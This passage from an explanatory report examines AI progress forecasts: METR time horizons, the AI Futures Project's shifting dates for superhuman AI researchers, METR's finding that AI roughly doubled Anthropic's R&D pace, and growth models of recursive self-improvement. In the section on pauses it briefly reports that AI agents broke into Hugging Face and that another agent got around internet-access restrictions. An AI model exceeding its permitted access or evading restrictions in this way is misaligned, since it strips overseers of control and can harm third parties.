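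Suppose nevertheless that the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months. Reaching a working month of 167 hours, 10.4 times the starting horizon, would take 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours, 125 times the starting horizon, would take about seven doublings, or 28 months. The table shows the same calculation for the slower historical rate and for the 80% horizon.

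| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 4 months | 13.5 months, spring 2027 | 28 months, summer 2028 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 7 months | 24 months, early 2028 | 49 months, spring 2030 |
| 4 hours (80% success) | 4 months | 21.5 months, around the end of 2027 | 36 months, early 2029 |
| 4 hours (80% success) | 7 months | 38 months, spring 2029 | 63 months, mid-2031 |

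In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected the 50% horizon to reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031, so the faster trend has brought that date forward by at least a year and a half. The table also shows that the doubling time matters more than the starting value. If the true horizon in March 2026 was only 8 hours, every date for 50% success would be one doubling later, which is four or seven months. Changing the doubling time from four to seven months delays the date when the horizon reaches a working year by 21 months.

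*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, makes a similar projection but excludes models with horizons above 16 hours. Its error bands come from resampling the models thousands of times, so they do not include uncertainty about the tasks. That uncertainty may be large, because equal steps on METR's scale are not equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

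Some of the speed-up since 2023 may be an effect of the scale. The best models crossed its easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes. Growth since o1 is more likely to be real, because difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes.

The pace could also slow for reasons unrelated to measurement. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies began with little computing power for it and could increase that amount very quickly, but once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' total computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Some readers thought this was already visible in the 80% horizons, which had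 risen less steeply than the 50% horizons since OpenAI's o3.

### What a long horizon leaves out

A system that fails half the time is of little use unless someone can easily check its results. Programmers often can, by running the code. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* contrasted this with military operations, where failure has serious consequences, but made exceptions for data analysis and cyber operations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. Nobody has tested whether the curve for Mythos Preview holds that far, but if it does, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. An army could still use such a system to write a first draft of a supply plan, but not to run the supply line unsupervised.

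METR's tasks are also less messy than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored theirs on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. Second Thoughts adds that hardly any of the tasks involve other people, so the trend cannot show that AI will soon replace most remote workers.

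The horizon depends heavily on the type of task, even within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy to check, and two or three times shorter than METR's on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. An AI might therefore complete a self-contained project that would take a person weeks and still fail at an ordinary afternoon's work in the same company. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several factors of ten.

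### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

A timeline model needs an assumption about what AI must be able to do before progress speeds itself up. In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to give AI research a large boost. Systems pass the human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028, according to a co-author's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The US government begins to bring AI companies under its influence in early 2027, possibly after seeing that AI could be decisive in cyberwarfare, and China steals the leading American model and nearly keeps pace.

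The project has since revised its forecasts repeatedly. Until the summer of 2026, its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The later rows of the table refer to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is harder to build because it must also replace the people who decide what to research.

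| When stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind the scenario with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later. A major reason was the new assumption that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The press reported this as a retreat. The Japanese trade article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gave May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that relied on The Guardian, also gave 2034. People who still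 quote 2034 as Kokotajlo's median are using a superseded figure that referred to superintelligence, not AGI.

The dates then moved earlier again. Observer (2026) reported in April that the scenario's authors judged progress to be running at about two thirds of the pace they had described, and now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. That same month, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. After METR's new measurements, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

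Kokotajlo's second change exposed a weakness in the method, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder requires. In August 2026 the project therefore gave most weight to uplift among a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift's excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, thought the excess doubled every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The excess must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028. Lifland set his own forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The change of method shortened the forecasts only slightly.

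### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled and attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. This was the main reason for their 10 November forecast of SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

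The post uses several methods to date SAR. Some of them extend a single trend, and the last uses the full AI Futures Model.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about experiments keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | late 2027 |
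| Uplift per unit of capability | Each further gain in capability adds more to uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI can keep improving its own software without better hardware | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate count | February 2027 |

Research taste is a scientist's sense of which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Lifland and colleagues project it along a straight line and get 2027, without assuming that automation speeds up progress any further. There is some separate evidence that AI's research taste is improving. In October 2026, the research group P-Zero Research published TasteVal, a test of eight AI development tasks with a standard set by 24 human experts. AI's score had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5,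 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). Partly because of this result, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to think that full self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. But TasteVal tests only how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results. Researchers must also choose which problems to work on, and a company could not replace them with an AI that can't do this.

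The labour uplift method gives the latest date, but it relies on reports from staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The date for uplift per unit of capability depends on the same reports. It is December 2027 if they are accurate, and July if all of the speed-up from AI has come in the past year.

For the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues ran many simulations with different assumptions and kept those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for SAR in the remaining simulations is February 2027, three months after the post. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because in most of the simulations they had kept, the speed-up was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

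Very few simulations pass this filter. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The assumptions explain part of it. The December 2025 revision had lowered the speed-up expected before full automation, and METR found a larger one than expected at that stage. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers twice as productive. If labour and computing power count equally, doubling all research labour speeds up progress only about 1.4 times, and programming is only part of that labour.

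Other well-informed people were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When a measurement seems this unlikely, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's forecast. The filter treats 1.7 as correct and attributes the whole surprise to the model's assumptions, so it favours early dates.

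The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them draw on information from Anthropic, either through METR or from the company's own reports about its staff. One error in that information could shift several dates together. The methods do support the weaker conclusion that if AI really is speeding Anthropic up by 1.7 times, SAR is likely before the end of 2028 under a wide range of assumptions.

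### Replies to the November forecast

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters have moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why it took a report from METR to change people's minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. If the forecasters had been too slow to react to that earlier evidence, some of their November shift was overdue, and the report contributed less than the size of the shift suggests.

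Outsiders cannot check how strong METR's evidence is, because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's figures, released later in November, showed only a small rise in its rate of progress on a similar measure. If Anthropic is an exception, SAR could still arrive early there, but a forecast for the whole industry would need evidence from more than one company.

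Naam goes further and rejects the trend lines themselves. He uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside their companies to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasters who cannot measure the newest models on METR's tasks often infer a horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 80% horizon has doubled with about every five-point rise in the index. Horizons inferred this way are 33 times as long as the one Naam calculates for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. By his figures, the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

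Much of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to each project. In a test by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to work through real issues from METR's own software as its maintainers did. Naam mentions an estimate that this effect is up to tenfold and objects that his gaps are larger. But dividing a 33-fold gap by 10 leaves a factor of about 3, close to Redwood Research's estimate for ordinary tasks inside AI companies.

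A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the scenario predicted. If that continues, no fixed correction will turn a benchmark trend into a date for automating real research. Redwood Research, writing a few months earlier, did not see the gap growing quickly. Four months of data from one company cannot settle the disagreement, and another year of the same figures would be more useful than any refinement of the models.

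Naam had already argued in September 2026, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI's ability to improve itself would need to be five to ten times stronger to keep progress accelerating. He still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He disagrees with Lifland and colleagues mainly about whether SAR would quickly lead to something much more powerful and how far away it is.

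### Pauses and calls to slow down

The November dates hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In late September, OpenAI stopped other training and tool use of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

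These pauses were responses to particular failures, not attempts to hold back the whole field. A two-week pause delays a company's next model by about two weeks, or less if its researchers use the time to prepare. The pauses also did not prevent the acceleration that METR reported, since METR's estimate for Anthropic runs to October 2026 and so includes the summer. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November.

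Industry leaders have also called for a more general slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing. Their companies committed only to the evaluators, who can report how fast a company is moving but do not slow it down. President Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and proposed that companies use this as a measure for pacing. A shared measure would make an agreement easier to check, but the companies have yet to agree on a limit.

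A real slowdown would delay the dates considerably. If SAR would otherwise arrive in September 2027, ten months after the post, halving the pace of progress from November 2026 would postpone it to July 2028. A year-long halt followed by a return to full speed would postpone it to September 2028. Either would require the leading companies to act together, because a company that slowed down alone would delay only its own SAR. So far they have not done this, and the condition in the November forecast still holds.

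## What has been measured about AI speeding up AI research

The November forecasts are based on METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. Earlier studies mainly measured how quickly programmers finished particular tasks or how productive they felt. Both can rise a lot while the pace of progress hardly changes, so the older results are less comparable to METR's than they seem.

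### Faster tasks, more productive researchers and faster progress

AI can speed up a single task, a researcher's total output, or the pace at which a company's models improve, and the gain usually shrinks from each of these to the next. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 16 of them writing code and the other 24 choosing experiments, waiting for them to run, interpreting the results and talking to colleagues. An AI that makes coding five times faster cuts the 16 hours to 3.2. The same work now takes 27.2 hours, so the researcher can do 1.47 times as much in a week. Even if coding took no time, the other 24 hours of work would limit the researcher to 1.67 times as much work.

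Experiments also need computing power, so progress speeds up by less than labour does. If the two are weighted equally, a 1.47-fold gain in labour raises the pace of progress by the square root of 1.47, or 1.21. A fivefold gain in coding speed therefore makes progress 21% faster.

The example assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but easier coding may change that mix. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who saw the company find promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". Being able to test ten ideas instead of two may be more valuable than the hours saved.

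The same arithmetic applies to weapons research, where more of the work is physical. If building and testing prototypes takes 60% of a missile programme's time, and AI can't shorten that part, the programme can run at most 1.67 times as fast, however good the design software becomes.

### Trials and surveys of programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial measuring how AI affects developers' speed on single tasks. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

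They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. METR ran a new study in late 2025, but some developers no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI. One told METR (2026) that working the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. A trial underestimates the speed-up if it leaves out the tasks on which AI saves the most time. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR takes the new data as a sign that newer models make developers faster, but it no longer considers the method reliable enough to establish by how much.

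Surveys avoid this selection problem, but they depend on people's judgement of their own work. METR asked 349 technical workers how much the AI tools of early 2026 had changed the value of what they produced. METR's *Featured Research* reports median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, but notes reasons to doubt the size of the effect. One reason is that participants in the 2025 trial thought they had saved a fifth of their time when they had actually lost time.

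### Anthropic's figures about its own staff

Anthropic's employees claim much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, those using the company's most capable unreleased model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double the gain staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

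METR had similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to judge the danger from automated research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected to the number of people asked and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before AI could do all of the research.

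A 12-fold gain, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with METR's own estimate of the pace of progress. If labour and computing power are weighted equally, 12 times the labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. Either staff overestimate their gains, or a shortage of computing power holds research back much more than the equal weighting implies. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because the newest model had only just finished training and had little time to affect results.

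Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on the amount of code merged at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa accepts that this does not mean eight times as much research, but every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. A simple calculation shows why the increase in output is so much smaller than the increase in code. If coding accounts for a third of the value of research work, and nothing else speeds up, eight times the code raises output by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2.

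Kwa's result holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI-written code may be longer than necessary. Other people at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling output per researcher would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast under the equal weighting.

Anthropic also publishes an index that estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean faster research, because Claude may be leading the easiest quarter of the work, or people may spend as long checking the results as they would have spent producing them.

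Work led by Claude also cannot explain how the acceleration started, because METR dates the change of pace to around October 2025, and four months later Claude was still leading almost none of the research. Any early contribution from AI must have come from helping human researchers, and Anthropic's staff told METR that a year later this was still the main way AI sped up their work.

### What METR did at Anthropic

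METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trains its models, how much computing power it uses in different areas, and figures on headcount, code and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with the two people they believe know most about measuring acceleration at the company. In a passage Zvi quotes, METR acknowledges that in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

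The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with different sets of benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a figure of around two.

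Anthropic's published estimates were lower. In September, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

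METR's judgement combines the index with the interviews and the confidential evidence. Most of the project's staff now think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although they still disagree among themselves. Their range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the index's confidence interval because it also allows for the index being a poor measure of progress.

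### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain Anthropic's speedup. The company uses more each year, but it also did so in the earlier period. AI research also tends to yield less as the easy discoveries run out, so METR would have expected progress to stay at its old pace unless some other input had grown remarkably.

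AI is the obvious candidate for the cause, because the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and researchers in several parts of the company described large gains. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez writes that they cannot explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The figure is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

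The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast follows from these numbers. If overall progress is 2 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of that on a multiplicative scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or 1.74. A simpler method takes 80% of the increase above the old pace. With the index figure of 1.9, that is 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, so AI's part is 1.72. The choice of method matters little compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, which the table shows using the simpler method.

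| Overall pace compared with before | AI's part if it caused half of the increase | AI's part if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 |

METR is fairly sure that AI caused most of the increase, but not of the exact share, so any value between the two right-hand columns is plausible. Ryan Greenblatt's low forecast for this year would fit the top row, but he has since said that he was seriously wrong and now forecasts superintelligence much earlier than he did.

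### Doubts about the doubling

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on this material but not what the material was. It concedes that readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even with access to all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

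Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. Details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and he argued that publishing them would also show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a sensible reason for secrecy if the acceleration is dangerous, but secrecy also suits a company that was preparing to sell shares and wanted to protect its methods. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

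The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently, because Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Setting that jump aside, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If 80% of that increase is due to AI, AI alone would make progress 1.32 times as fast. METR's finding about computing power does not rule this out, because a budget that grows steadily can still go into one unusually large run. The models trained after Mythos are a better test, since progress should return to its old rate if the jump was a one-off. Zvi thinks the unreleased models already make the single-jump account untenable. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR does say the confidential evidence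 made it take the doubling more seriously, but readers who have not seen that evidence cannot judge how far it answers Ord.

Anthropic's later progress could also look fast because its earlier progress was slow. METR lists reasons why the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. Its acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, so it may have been catching up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI progress across the industry sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. If Anthropic benefited from the methods behind those models later than its rivals did, part of its acceleration after October 2025 would be the same speedup, delayed.

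METR's other explanation for the smaller gap is that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced after checking it against public data. But OpenAI's figures from later in November showed only a small rise in its own pace, which fits the idea that a factor specific to Anthropic played a role. The figures do not show whether that factor was better use of AI or a slower start.

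All these scores come from tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check, and METR has the same doubt about its own result. Most military staff work is harder to check, because a plan for moving a division has no answer key. A doubling on the index therefore does not mean that AI is learning staff work twice as quickly.

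The index could also miss real progress. It has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the world, and METR notes that growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Some growth rates also rose again shortly before the assessment ended. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times.

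### What the November report changes about earlier evidence

METR's 2025 trial is now a poor guide to whether AI helps AI researchers. It found a 19% slowdown, but METR's February results had already shown that this figure was out of date for newer tools. The November report describes a company where the overall pace has risen, which would be strange if AI were still slowing its programmers down. The report does not contradict the trial, which covered older models and different people and measured a different quantity. The trial's finding that programmers misjudged how much AI helped them still holds, and it is one reason METR relied so little on the 12-fold claims.

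Some of Naam's doubts still hold. Anthropic turned out to have accelerated markedly, though public models did not yet show it. But in September he disputed that AI improves itself strongly enough to keep progress accelerating, and a single year's doubling does not settle that, because a one-time rise to a faster pace would look the same so far. The report also measures progress mainly with benchmarks, so it does not weaken his later evidence from real tasks inside companies.

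### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Theft could also affect the balance of power between states, because a government that copied such a model could use it to speed up its own AI research.

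Anthropic updated the threshold in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) and reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was correct, but readers could hardly have guessed how close the figure was to 2. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

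Anthropic changed its position within a week of METR's report. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company said, with some uncertainty, that it did not think that model had met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the investor filing takes future models into account.

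Anthropic says it did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models, so the filing is weaker evidence of a measured doubling than it first seems. If the threshold counts only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, METR's central estimates would not quite reach it. With AI responsible for 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one before AI alone had doubled it.

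On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin training its next base model in January instead of November, to give itself time to improve security and alignment. He also said that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, so two weeks is a noticeable part of the time between models. A slowdown after the rule took effect would therefore be some evidence of how much the newest model contributes to that research.

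Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes both measures. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training run by more than a month. The waiting period exempts safety and alignment work, and Anthropic itself decides what separates that work from capabilities work.

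## Growth models of a technological acceleration

Anthropic now seems to improve its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Economists first wrote equations for this kind of feedback to explain the growth of whole economies. Applied to AI research, the equations are consistent with anything from a short spurt to a tenfold acceleration within two years, because nobody has measured their most important parameter well. Feedback through chips, robots and factories would be slower, and most weapons depend on factories and test ranges as well as research.

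### Feedback loops from software to factories

The fastest loop needs only software. AI helps a developer find better algorithms, training data and code for the next system. That system can then start on the next round of research using chips the developer already owns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times lower or higher, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

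AI can also help engineers design chips that do more calculations per dollar. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that calculations per dollar have recently grown by a factor of about 1.35 a year, doubling every 2.3 years. This loop is slower because manufacturers have to make each new chip before it can run any AI.

Chip production is a separate loop, in which AI plans factories, directs the people who build them and eventually operates robots there. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, but investment has driven that growth so far. Spending that doubled every seven months would soon exceed what any economy can afford, so keeping up this pace would require much cheaper chips or factories.

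In the industrial loop, robots mine and refine materials and use them to build more robots, power stations and chip factories. The additional chips run more AI, which speeds up software research again. This loop would probably start last.

### A simple model of the software loop

Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research the chips can do in a month, and let C be all the research effort that has gone into AI so far. Two equations then describe the loop:

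A = C^r and dC/dt = A

The exponent r is the return to research. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles the level of software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the level, r is 2. In the second equation, effort accumulates faster as the software improves, because the AI does the research.

For A to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

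| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for all five | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years | no limit |
| 0.83 | 12, 13.8, 15.9, 18.4, 21.2 | 6.8 years | no limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | no limit |
| 1.4 | 12, 9.8, 8.1, 6.6, 5.4 | 3.5 years | 67 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years | 41 months |

With r above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into a finite time. This is impossible because chips can do only so much with any software, so r must fall below 1 as AI approaches that limit. The limit may be far away. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does, and matching the brain's efficiency alone would allow about 17 doublings.

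When the value is below 1, the loop still exists but fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, which must have saved time for the Xerox employees designing the next one but led to no noticeable explosion in photocopiers. A value slightly below 1 would still bring large changes. At 0.83, the software becomes 32 times better in under seven years. Whether the value is just above or just below 1 therefore matters much less over the first few years than over the long run.

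### Estimates of the return to research

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared its growth with how quickly algorithms came to need less computing power for the same result. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

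Computer chess has better data, because the ratings of chess programs show their progress over time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Erdil and colleagues found an r of 0.83 for chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate only about one standard error below 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, takes a value of about 1.25 from the same study as typical of several kinds of software.

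Papers are a poor measure of research effort at companies that publish little, so Ho and Whitfill also used OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96. The inputs leave out the academic work OpenAI drew on, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

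Chan and colleagues work out what the central estimates would mean in practice. They use a more general equation, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also sets out:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

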